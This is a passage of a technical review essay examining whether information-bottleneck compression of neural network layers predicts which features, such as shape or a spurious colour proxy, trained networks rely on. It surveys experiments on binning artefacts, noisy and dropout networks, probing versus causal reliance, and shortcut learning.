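# Does information compression predict which features trained networks rely on?

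## What does it mean for a network to compress, or to rely on a feature?

Compression theories of deep learning hold that neural networks learn by discarding information. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit records the stroke's thickness, the digit's tilt, the ink's colour and a lot of noise, hardly any of which helps to tell a 3 from an 8. One family of theories holds that the layers of a trained network keep whatever predicts the answer and drop the rest. Another holds that training settles on the rule that takes the fewest bits to write down. If either idea is correct, people might be able to use it to work out in advance which of several predictive features a network will rely on. Whether networks compress and whether compression would reveal which features they rely on are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on the definitions used.

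### Training, and a running example

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible label. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network predicts the labels of a small batch of examples. The training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, has no explicit compression objective, so any compression that occurs is a by-product.

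In an invented data set of coloured digits, half the images have label 0 and half have label 1. The digit in each image has one of two shapes, and the shape always matches the label. The digit is also either red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of the images.

If the colours are reversed, so that every red digit turns green and every green one red, a network that classifies by shape (a shape-user) still gets every image right. A colour-user's score falls from 90% to 10%, because colour now points to the wrong label nine times in ten. A network could also classify by colour and memorise the exceptions in its training set. It would then score 100% on the training set, 90% on new images of the same kind and 10% on new images with the colours reversed.

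This example is based on the Colored MNIST experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which used real handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on test data where the link between colour and label was reversed. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the same test. But the experimenters had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels, which made colour a better predictor than shape, so a network trained only to minimise training error should use colour. In the invented data set, shape is the better predictor, so the statistics of the data would not explain a network's reliance on colour.

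### Information, sufficiency and the bottleneck

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y) has entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). The balanced label has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. If 99 labels in 100 were 0, the entropy would be about 0.08 bits, because the label would be nearly certain.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. In the coloured digits, knowing the shape removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the label, and knowing the colour removes part of it.

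Let X be the input, Y the label, and T a representation, meaning the activations of a layer, treated as a function of X. Because T depends only on X, it cannot carry more information about the label than X does, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A representation is *sufficient* when the two sides are equal. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the equivalent condition I(X;Y|T) = 0, which means that once T is known, the input provides no further information about the label.

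Sufficiency doesn't require compression, since an exact copy of the input is sufficient. A *minimal* sufficient representation keeps all the information X has about Y and as little else about X as possible, so it has the smallest I(X;T) of any sufficient representation. A layer that records stroke thickness as well as the digit's shape is sufficient but not minimal. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) gives the classical version, in which a sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

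For most real data exact minimal sufficiency is too much to ask. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, replaces it with a trade-off, and Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied that trade-off to the layers of deep networks. The principle is to choose T so as to minimise

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

Here I(X;T) is the information the representation holds about the input, which counts as a cost. I(T;Y) is the information it holds about the label, which counts as a benefit. The positive number β sets how many bits of cost one bit of benefit is worth. With β at 1 or below, a constant T that carries no information at all is already optimal, because T can never carry more about Y than it carries about X. As β grows, the best T keeps more detail and approaches a minimal sufficient representation. (Some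 papers attach β to the other term, which reverses its meaning.)

Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument for compression is about generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. If T can take K distinct values and the training set has n examples, an estimate of I(T;Y) from the training set can be too high by an amount of order K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). Each extra bit that a layer keeps about the input doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. This worst-case bound gives a compressed representation a better guarantee, but it doesn't show that a network must compress in order to generalise.

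Tishby and Zaslavsky held that networks should ideally learn approximate minimal sufficient statistics. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach this optimum, only that they would move towards it. Two years later, according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made the stronger claim that ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent is inherently aimed at solving the bottleneck problem.

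### Three things called compression

The literature uses the one word for at least three quantities, and they can move independently.

In the bottleneck sense, a layer compresses when it holds less information about the input, so the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and the layer's activations T goes down. I(X;T) measures how much anyone could, in principle, work out about the input from the activations. In a network without randomness and with smooth activation functions such as tanh, two different inputs almost always produce activations that differ at least slightly, which is enough to tell them apart. Mutual information then stays at H(X) for a finite data set, or at infinity for continuous inputs, whatever the network has learned. To get a number that can change, researchers have to add noise or round the activations off, and Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026),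 in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, note that in large networks the results depend heavily on the estimator. Researchers have long disputed whether layers compress in this sense during training.

*Tighter geometry* means that the activations for inputs of the same class cluster more closely. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that earlier experiments had in effect measured this clustering. Those experiments sorted activations into bins and computed the mutual information between the input and the bin. When same-class activations cluster, more of them fall in the same bin, so the binned estimate drops even though the true mutual information has not changed. With a data set of 4,096 inputs and very fine bins, the estimate returned to the full 12 bits needed to identify an input. Geometry shows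 which inputs a layer maps to similar activations. This matters because later layers may be unable to use very small differences, but it does not measure what information the activations contain.

Compression can mean *a shorter description of the learned rule*, where the rule is the function the network computes. The description length is the number of bits needed to state a predictive rule plus the number needed to state the labels given that rule, and there are several ways to count those bits. It can measure how complicated a regularity the network has found, relative to an agreed code. The rule "label 1 if the digit is green" takes few bits to state, but it gets a tenth of the labels wrong, and correcting each of those takes more bits.

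Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a partial link between compression of representations and compression of weights. Their inequality splits the information that a layer's activations hold about the training inputs into a part that flows through the layer's mapping, taken as fixed, and a part that reflects how much the mapping itself depends on the training data. A short description of the weights limits only the second part. For example, a layer that copies its input has a very short description but discards nothing. Yang and colleagues also cite an encoder that memorises the label of every training image. Its output looks highly compressed by the classical bottleneck criterion, but the rule that produces it is as long as the data set. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, derive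 a closer connection, in which limiting the information in the weights also limits the information in the activations, but their setting includes noise that an ordinary network need not have. For most purposes, it is safer not to treat evidence about one kind of compression as evidence about the other.

### Features and proxies

A feature is a property that can be computed from the input, such as a digit's shape or colour. Its predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in the training data, which in the example is 100% for shape and 90% for colour.

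Availability is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for whatever makes a network use a feature more than the statistics alone would warrant. Taken literally, that definition risks being circular, since a feature would count as available because the network used it. The paper's experiments avoid this by fixing availability before training. They use artificial data in which one feature has a larger amplitude than another, lies under fewer layers of nonlinear scrambling, or covers more pixels, and then test which features the trained network uses. Any attempt to predict feature use from availability likewise needs a measure of availability that doesn't depend on which features the network ends up using.

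A proxy feature, also called a shortcut or spurious feature, predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each kind of object always appeared in particular corners, and the network learned to use location. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement could not reveal this, because shape and location predicted the same label in all of them.

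Colour in the coloured digits is a proxy in this sense. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as something that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the position of the digit on the page. Colour carries information about the label, so it is not a nuisance, and theorems about networks discarding nuisances do not automatically apply to it.

### Decodable and relied on

A network relies on a feature such as colour to the degree that its output changes when that feature is altered and everything else stays fixed. One common method for checking whether a trained network uses colour is to freeze the network and train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read colour from the activations of some layer. If the probe succeeds, colour is *decodable* from that layer, but the network may not rely on it.

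The clearest evidence that a network can encode a feature without relying on it comes from untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on image classifiers with random weights, using pictures that varied in shape, texture and colour. The probes could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network, and could decode shape and texture well above chance. The untrained network performed no task, so it was not relying on any of these features to perform one.

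In trained networks, too, the information a probe can read from the activations can differ from the information the network uses. The experiments in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in both directions, using image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count. In language models, the difference seems to be more a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations into thousands of components. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing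 ones that mattered to both probe and model flipped between 13% and 27%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the figures were closer, at 8.5% for the probe-only components and 12.2% for the shared ones, so the probe gave some indication of what the model used, though a poor one.

Testing whether a network relies on a feature therefore requires intervening on that feature. With the coloured digits, one can recolour a single image and measure the change in output probability. This is better than measuring accuracy alone because a network may lose confidence well before it changes its answer. One can also shuffle the colours across the whole data set and measure how much the loss rises. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this quantity model reliance and distinguishes it from the result of retraining without the feature. A network retrained on grey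 digits could reach 100% accuracy by using shape, but that would not show whether the original network relied on colour.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that shuffling one of several correlated features produces combinations the model has never seen, so its errors may reflect unfamiliarity. The 10% of mismatched images in the example reduce this problem, because every pairing of shape and colour occurs in training. The choice of test can also change the conclusion. In an influential experiment, image classifiers shown pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another mostly followed texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local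 shape by cutting the image into small patches and scrambling them. Conflict tests, such as reversing the colours of the digits, show which cue the network follows when cues disagree, while suppression tests, such as turning the digits grey, show which cue it needs.

When two features each carry some information the other lacks, the best possible classifier uses both, so Hermann and colleagues measure how much more a network relies on the proxy than that classifier does. In the coloured digits, shape determines the label and colour adds no further information, so the right amount of reliance on colour is zero.

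### The claim under test

The claim that compression predicts feature use has two versions. Each combines a statement about training with a statement about what an observer could infer from it.

The hypothesis about representations is that a trained network's layers approach a minimal sufficient representation of the input, and that we can infer from this which predictive features the network relies on.

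In the version about rules, training settles on the rule with the shortest description. If so, we could predict before training what the network will do when the colours are reversed, by comparing the description length of "go by shape" with that of "go by colour, and list the exceptions".

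## Do the layers of a network compress the input during training?

The best-known evidence that layers compress comes from *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), which used a very small network. Its inputs were patterns of 12 binary values, which stood for 12 points on a sphere. There are 4,096 such patterns, so it takes 12 bits to identify one. Each pattern had a label, 0 or 1, that stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of each other gives 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group, which takes at most 6 bits to state. A network could therefore discard half of the information in its input without losing anything relevant to the label.

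### Fitting, then compression

The network's layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Its hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Large positive or negative inputs fall on the flat ends of the S, where the unit saturates, meaning its output hardly changes. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and defined a layer's representation T as the list of bins its activations fell into. They had all 4,096 inputs, so they could calculate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) by counting how often each list occurred with each input and each label.

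They plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one, and traced its path during training. Averaged over 50 networks with different random starting weights, the paths had two parts. In the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), called the fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. After about epoch 350, the estimated information about the input began to fall, and it kept falling for thousands of epochs. On this account, networks spend most of their training compressing. The final layers also lay close to the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows.

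Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression phase to noise in stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, gradients from different batches mostly point in similar directions, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. Once the error is small, the average gradient shrinks and the differences between batches dominate, so the weights move randomly among values that keep the error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement ends in the most disordered set of weights compatible with low error, and that such weights maximize H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. Because the entropy of the input is fixed, maximizing H(X|T) minimizes I(X;T). They believed this was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

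One of their results fits this last belief poorly. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression. They thought the two phases were a general property of training with stochastic gradient descent, but said this needed checking on larger problems.

### Changing the units, the data and the noise

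Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which many practical networks use and which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. A larger ReLU network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, did not compress either, although they used a different estimator for it. Softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave no compression, and softsign, which flattens at both ends more gently than tanh, gave a little. Compression thus varied with the shape of the activation function, while the tanh and ReLU networks both generalised well.

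Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation in the small networks tested. A tanh network compressed and generalised on the original task, but when Saxe and colleagues trained it on 30% of the data, it compressed and overfitted. ReLU networks generalised without compressing, as did some linear networks, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum. Other linear networks overfitted badly, even though their information about the input changed in much the same way during training. Compression could still help in some settings, and Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) have since proved a bound on generalisation error that involves I(X;T).

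Saxe and colleagues tested the claim about noise directly by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set and so has no randomness from batch to batch. Tanh networks compressed just as much this way, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The switch from agreeing to disagreeing gradients also occurred in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues found a gap in the theoretical argument too. The random walk describes how the final weights would vary across many training runs, but it doesn't follow that the weights from any single run leave the most uncertainty about that network's inputs.

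### How binning makes a unit seem to compress

A single unit is enough to explain the dependence on tanh. Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs: −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Identifying one takes 3 bits. The unit multiplies the input by a weight w and applies either tanh or ReLU, and an observer sorts the output into bins of width 0.2. The unit is deterministic, so the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned output.

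| Weight w | Binned estimate, tanh unit (bits) | Binned estimate, ReLU unit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When w is 0.05, all eight tanh outputs are close to zero and fall into two bins according to their sign, so the estimate is 1 bit. At 0.6 the outputs spread out and each has its own bin. At 5 the unit saturates. The four positive inputs give roughly 0.987, 0.9999, 0.9999994 and 0.999999996, which all fall in the top bin, and the four negative inputs fall in the bottom bin, so the estimate returns to 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh unit's estimate follows this column downward, rising and then falling.

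But the eight tanh outputs are different numbers at every weight in the table, so the unit always holds 3 bits about the input. Binning causes both the rise and the fall in its estimate. The ReLU unit does lose information, because it turns all four negative inputs into zero and so can never hold more than 2 bits, yet its estimate never falls.

Saxe and colleagues worked out the same case for a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and 30 bins, and the tanh estimate again rose and then fell towards 1 bit. They also confirmed that units in the full tanh network saturate during training. When they made the bins narrower towards the ends of the range, where saturated activations crowd together, most of the layers no longer showed compression, although the network and its training were unchanged.

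### Why the true information stays put

For continuous inputs, the true mutual information is usually infinite, so the estimate does not settle on a finite value as the bins get finer. If a tanh unit's output is written as a binary fraction, each extra digit narrows the range of possible inputs and adds roughly one bit of information, and the digits never end. Formally, I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X), where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables. Once X is known, T is a single point, so h(T|X) is minus infinity and I(X;T) is infinite.

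Amjad and Geiger proved that this holds for continuous inputs and many common activation functions, including tanh, for almost any setting of the weights. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of the experiments on this question, also covers finite data sets, where I(X;T) nearly always stays at the entropy of the input. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, I(X;T) is about 13.3 bits both before and after training. Layers of ReLU units can merge inputs exactly, as the single unit in the table does, but wide layers rarely merge whole images.

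Any change in the estimate during training must therefore come from the estimation method. Geiger shows that methods that add hypothetical noise respond to clustering, as binning does, because they depend on the distance between activations relative to the size of the noise. Both kinds of estimate also drop if the activations all shrink together while the bins or the noise stay the same size.

The estimated information that a hidden layer carries about the input can shrink without any change in the function the network computes. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, and multiplies its input by 10 on the way in and by 1 on the way out. A second network multiplies by 1 and then by 10. Both compute the same function, so they generalise identically. If the input is Gaussian with variance 1, and we add noise of variance 1 to the hidden unit to measure the information, the estimate is ½ log₂(1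 + 10²), or about 3.3 bits, for the first network and 0.5 bits for the second. Saxe and colleagues used a family of networks like this to argue that such estimates cannot be used to compare architectures.

The estimates can also increase from one layer to the next, which true mutual information with the input cannot do in a simple chain of layers. Each layer in such a chain gets all its information about the input from the layer before it. In one network that Geiger discusses, the estimate for the fourth hidden layer stayed above the estimate for the third throughout training. The fourth layer had 12 units and the third only 2, so the fourth had many more possible combinations of bins.

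Nothing in the original network required the estimate to use 30 bins, and using a different number reversed the finding. An estimate at a sensible resolution could still track which differences later layers can use.

### Four attempts at a better measurement

The smallest fix is to adapt the bins or the noise to the activations. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), whose work Geiger reviews, placed the bin edges at percentiles of each layer's activations and recomputed them at every epoch. The tanh unit in the table would then get the same score at every weight, because increasing the weight never changes the order of its outputs. Chelombiev and colleagues found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average. Depending on the random starting weights, the estimate could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay flat. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, did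 produce compression in ReLU networks. These estimates correct for the scale of the activations, so the compression they detect is clustering.

Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network instead. They added Gaussian noise to every unit's output during training, which made the noise part of the network's computation and I(X;T) finite. The information in such a network falls when the noisy activations for different inputs overlap, because the activations then no longer reveal which input produced them. A fall is therefore a real loss of information, and they found that it went together with tighter clusters of activations. But the information could rise and fall several times in a single run rather than falling in one phase, and a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to rotations prevented compression even with tanh units. The noisy networks performed much like ordinary ones, but hardly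 anyone uses them in practice.

A third approach restricts the activations to a few values. In a binary network every activation is −1 or +1, so a layer of 20 units can hold at most 20 bits. Geiger describes two such experiments, with different results. Raj and colleagues found that the layers of binary networks gained information about the label and lost information about the input at the same time, with no separate compression phase. Nguyen and Choi used binary units that switch on at random, with probabilities set by the layer below, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. In their networks the information about the input rose throughout training, and there was no compression phase even when they added a training term that rewarded compression.

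The repair closest to everyday practice uses dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers during training to discourage overfitting. Usually the random numbers are 0 and 1, so each unit is either off or unchanged. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that the information is still infinite in this case, because there is always some chance that no unit is off. The layer then reveals the input as exactly as it would without dropout, which is enough to make the average infinite. If the random numbers come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve centred on 1, the information becomes finite under mild conditions. Because the noise multiplies the activations, shrinking them all also shrinks the noise, so a change of scale alone can't register as compression.

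With this method, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer saw clear compression in three image classifiers with accuracies of 94% to 99%, but binned estimates for the same networks showed none. So binning can miss compression as well as show compression that isn't there, although they note that the binned estimates may have needed more data. In another experiment, which added a penalty on information during training, the full-sized network compressed when the penalty was weak, but a version with a quarter as many filters gained information throughout.

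This is the best evidence that layers in fairly ordinary networks can lose information about the input, though it covers only one layer per network. Even so, the layers often held orders of magnitude more information about the input than about the label. A minimal sufficient representation of ten equally common classes would need about 3.3 bits, and these layers ended far above that.

### Does less information mean tighter clusters?

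Goldfeld and colleagues' work on noisy networks suggested that losing information and forming clusters are parts of the same process. If so, researchers could use clustering as a proxy for information loss, which is harder to measure. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested this on about 500 models trained on five data sets, four of images and one of news articles. They measured each model once, after training, so their results compare finished networks and don't show whether information fell during training.

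Their measure of clustering comes from research on neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho gave that name in 2020 to something that happens late in the training of accurate classifiers: in the last layer before the output, the activations for each class draw together until they nearly coincide, and the class centres spread out evenly. For c classes, where class i has centre μᵢ and its activations have variance Varᵢ around it, the measure is

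NC = 1/(c(c−1)) × Σ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

with the sum running over all pairs of classes. High values mean loose clusters. Two classes that each have variance 1 and whose centres lie 10 apart score 0.01; if the centres are only 2 apart, the score is 0.25.

To make the mutual information finite, Adilova and colleagues used two kinds of noise. The first group of models added noise to the representation and learned how much to add for each input. Their training objective, the conditional entropy bottleneck, penalised the information that the representation holds about the input beyond the class label, and a setting β determined how much correct classification counted against this penalty. Adilova and colleagues trained these models at seven values of β, using a plain fully connected network and three convolutional ones, the standard design for images. The second group used continuous dropout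 with a fixed amount of noise, in three convolutional networks and a small language model. Here they varied an extra term in the objective that pushed the clusters to be tighter or looser. (The paper speaks of eight architectures, but one of them, DenseNet121, appears in both groups.)

Models that held less information about the input tended to have looser clusters, which correspond to higher NC. In the first group, the rank correlation between information and NC, which compares how the two measures order the models, was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. In the dropout group, it was −0.46 on training data.

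A toy model in the paper shows how this can happen. A representation can hold little information because all the inputs of a class map to nearly the same point, or because strong noise blurs everything. The clusters are tight only in the first case. A network can also have tight clusters and plenty of information, as long as the noise is smaller than the differences within each cluster. A low β produces the second, blurred kind of representation, because the model adds a lot of noise and separates the classes poorly. Much of the correlation in the first group therefore comes from β, which changed both measures at once. The dropout group is more informative, because the experimenters manipulated the clusters themselves while holding the noise setting fixed. The correlation was weaker in that group, and in a supplementary analysis that left out one of the dropout set-ups, it was only −0.28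 on test data.

The correlation also changed sign. Within three of the dropout configurations, it was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues describe these as cases of underfitting, normal training and overfitting, and suggest that how well a model generalises may drive both the information and the clustering. Three cases are weak evidence for that, especially since the first used a different network and data set from the other two. The estimates of information are also uncertain. When Adilova and colleagues tried two other estimators on one of the networks, one gave broadly similar results and the other never stabilised.

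The study does establish that clustering and information can't be used to measure each other, and that neither is a reliable sign of a good network. Some architectures let one reconstruct the input exactly from the later layers, which leaves very little room for neural collapse, yet they classify as well as competing architectures. Geiger notes that the convolutional layers of ordinary image networks also seem to keep every image in the data set distinct throughout training.

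### Two defences that measure something else

Some researchers accept that I(X;T) is the wrong quantity and look for another that does fall during training. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, base theirs on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. The standard example is a label that is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Either feature alone provides no information about the label, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergy. In the coloured digits, the information from the two features overlaps. Shape alone provides 1 bit about the label and colour alone about 0.53, but together they provide only 1.

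Instead of I(X;T), Westphal and colleagues measure how much information each input feature gives about the network's correct outputs by itself, and how much all the other features give together. They then average over the features. This average falls when the network's correct outputs depend more on combinations of features. It fell during training in small networks with five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the standard estimate showed compression only for tanh. It also fell in image networks of 20 to 110 layers. In the language model BERT, its path during training varied widely between runs until Westphal and colleagues began by training the model on random labels to erase some of what it had learned earlier.

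This pattern is more consistent than any found for I(X;T), and Westphal and colleagues link it to generalization. Among the image networks, a related measure of synergy was higher in those that lost less accuracy on new images (its correlation with the loss in accuracy was −0.79). But their main results again rest on binning, and for the image networks they first had to reduce 3,072 pixel values to 50 summary numbers. More importantly, their quantity involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so it gives one path for the whole network and doesn't measure what any hidden layer keeps. When a network classifies its training data perfectly, the quantity depends on the data alone, so any two such networks get the same value whichever features they use.

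Patel and Shwartz-Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, also measure compression in the hidden layers, but they count directions instead of bits. One can change an input slightly in many independent directions, for instance by brightening one pixel or another. The local rank of a layer is the number of independent directions to which its units respond, averaged over the data. Formally, it is the average rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's values (before the activation function) with respect to the input. In practice, derivatives are almost never exactly zero, so Patel and Shwartz-Ziv count only directions in which the response exceeds a threshold.

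In a three-layer network trained on artificial data and a four-layer one trained on MNIST, the local rank of every layer dropped late in training. A network with the smallest possible weights for its task provably has at least one layer whose local rank is below a certain bound, though real training may not reach that optimum.

Local rank comes closer than binning to measuring what people usually mean by discarding part of the input. If a layer's response to some direction were exactly zero around every input, later layers could not recover that direction. But local rank treats any response below a threshold as zero, so a direction it counts as lost may still be recoverable. Suppose a layer passes on one input value in full and a second at a thousandth of its size. With a threshold of a hundredth, the layer's local rank is 1, yet the next layer could multiply the second value by a thousand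 and get it back. Patel and Shwartz-Ziv argue that mutual information falls along with local rank, but their evidence comes from Gaussian data, where theory predicts the link, and from networks with built-in noise and an explicit bottleneck objective. In an ordinary network, the rank can drop while I(X;T) remains infinite.

### When layers compress

In ordinary networks without internal noise, layers generally do not compress the input in the strict sense of the information bottleneck. In networks with internal noise, the information a layer carries about the input can fall during training, as it did in several image classifiers with continuous dropout. It can also rise throughout training. The size of the network, the type of unit and the penalties used in training all affect whether it rises or falls. No experiment has shown that compression needs a separate phase or the randomness of stochastic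 gradient descent.

Geometric compression is more common. Units whose output levels off at both ends push activations together as their weights grow, weight decay can have a similar effect in ReLU networks, and accurate classifiers often draw each class into a tight cluster near the output. Small networks also respond to fewer directions of change by the end of training. These effects shrink some differences between inputs inside the network without erasing them, so a layer can still hold far more information about the input than the label requires. Linear networks gained information about the input overall while losing information about the parts that don't matter for the task, so a total in bits can hide what happens to a particular feature.

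## Do networks discard the information they do not use?

If the late layers of a trained network held a minimal sufficient representation, they would not contain features the network did not need.

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network to predict an output from 100 random numbers, when the output depended on only 30 of them. The hidden layer's information about those 30 rose steadily. Its information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, but its information about the input as a whole showed no compression. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, so it was not the separate later phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described.

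A unit's total information about its inputs can rise while its information about one of them falls. Suppose a unit adds a relevant and an irrelevant input, each an independent Gaussian with variance 1, and we add noise of variance 1 to keep the information finite. With both weights at 1, the unit holds 0.79 bits about the two inputs together and 0.29 bits about the irrelevant one. If training raises the relevant weight to 3 but doesn't change the irrelevant one, the total rises to 1.73 bits and the information about the irrelevant input drops to 0.07 bits. The irrelevant input still contributes as much to the sum as before, but it is harder to recover because the relevant input now varies the sum much more.

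The 70 irrelevant inputs had no connection with the output, so they are the easiest case for the theory. A proxy such as colour is a harder case because it does predict the label.

### Features that compete for the same label

Hermann and Lampinen tested this with pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and a deeper network, ResNet-50, using seven values of each feature, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers, using pictures in which the three features varied independently so that a probe could not have predicted the shape from the colour. They used the untrained networks as a baseline.

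When the label depended on only one of three features, training made that feature easier to decode, unless probes could decode it perfectly before training. The other two features became harder to decode, but probes could still decode them above chance.

In another version, shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. Probes could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape much less well. In two of the upper layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training, although shape alone was enough to solve the task. When shape was paired with texture instead, shape was easier to decode, and texture became harder to decode than before training in the last convolutional layer.

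Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data where one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time. Training generally made the second feature somewhat harder to decode, by about the same amount however often it matched the label, until the match reached 90%, when the feature became slightly easier to decode than before training. If this carries over to the coloured digits, where colour matches the label 90% of the time, colour would still be clearly decodable from the layers of a network that classifies purely by shape.

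For a harder test, they used strings of 32 bits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half contained a hard feature, the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance, they tested the trained network on data where only one of the two features still predicted the label. When the easy feature matched 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, although the hard one predicted the label better.

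Decodability tracked reliance for the hard feature but not for the easy one. Probes read the easy feature fairly well even when it predicted nothing. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better, even though they were trained on eight times as many examples as the network. Probes could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, but if the errors are independent, the XOR of two such bits is right only 68% of the time.

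In each competition, the winner was the feature that probes could read best before training. In both untrained image networks, the order was colour, then shape, then texture, which matches the results of both image competitions. In the untrained bit-string network, probes read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the hard one at chance. These comparisons are few and use artificial data, but they give a predictor that can be measured before training and doesn't depend on what training later discards.

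*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar pattern during training. Networks kept proxy features in their representations even after learning the reliable feature well, especially when the proxy was simpler.

### Networks that lose nothing

Most image networks contain steps that can give different inputs the same output, such as pooling, which can replace several neighbouring values with the largest. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) replaced all such steps before the output stage with reversible ones. Each block of the network splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and passes on b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions that doesn't have to be reversible. If a is 3, b is 5 and F(5) is 4, the block passes on 5 and 7. Computing F(5) again and subtracting it from 7 recovers the 3. A chain of these blocks therefore keeps all the information in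 the image until the final stage, which averages over positions and computes a score for each class.

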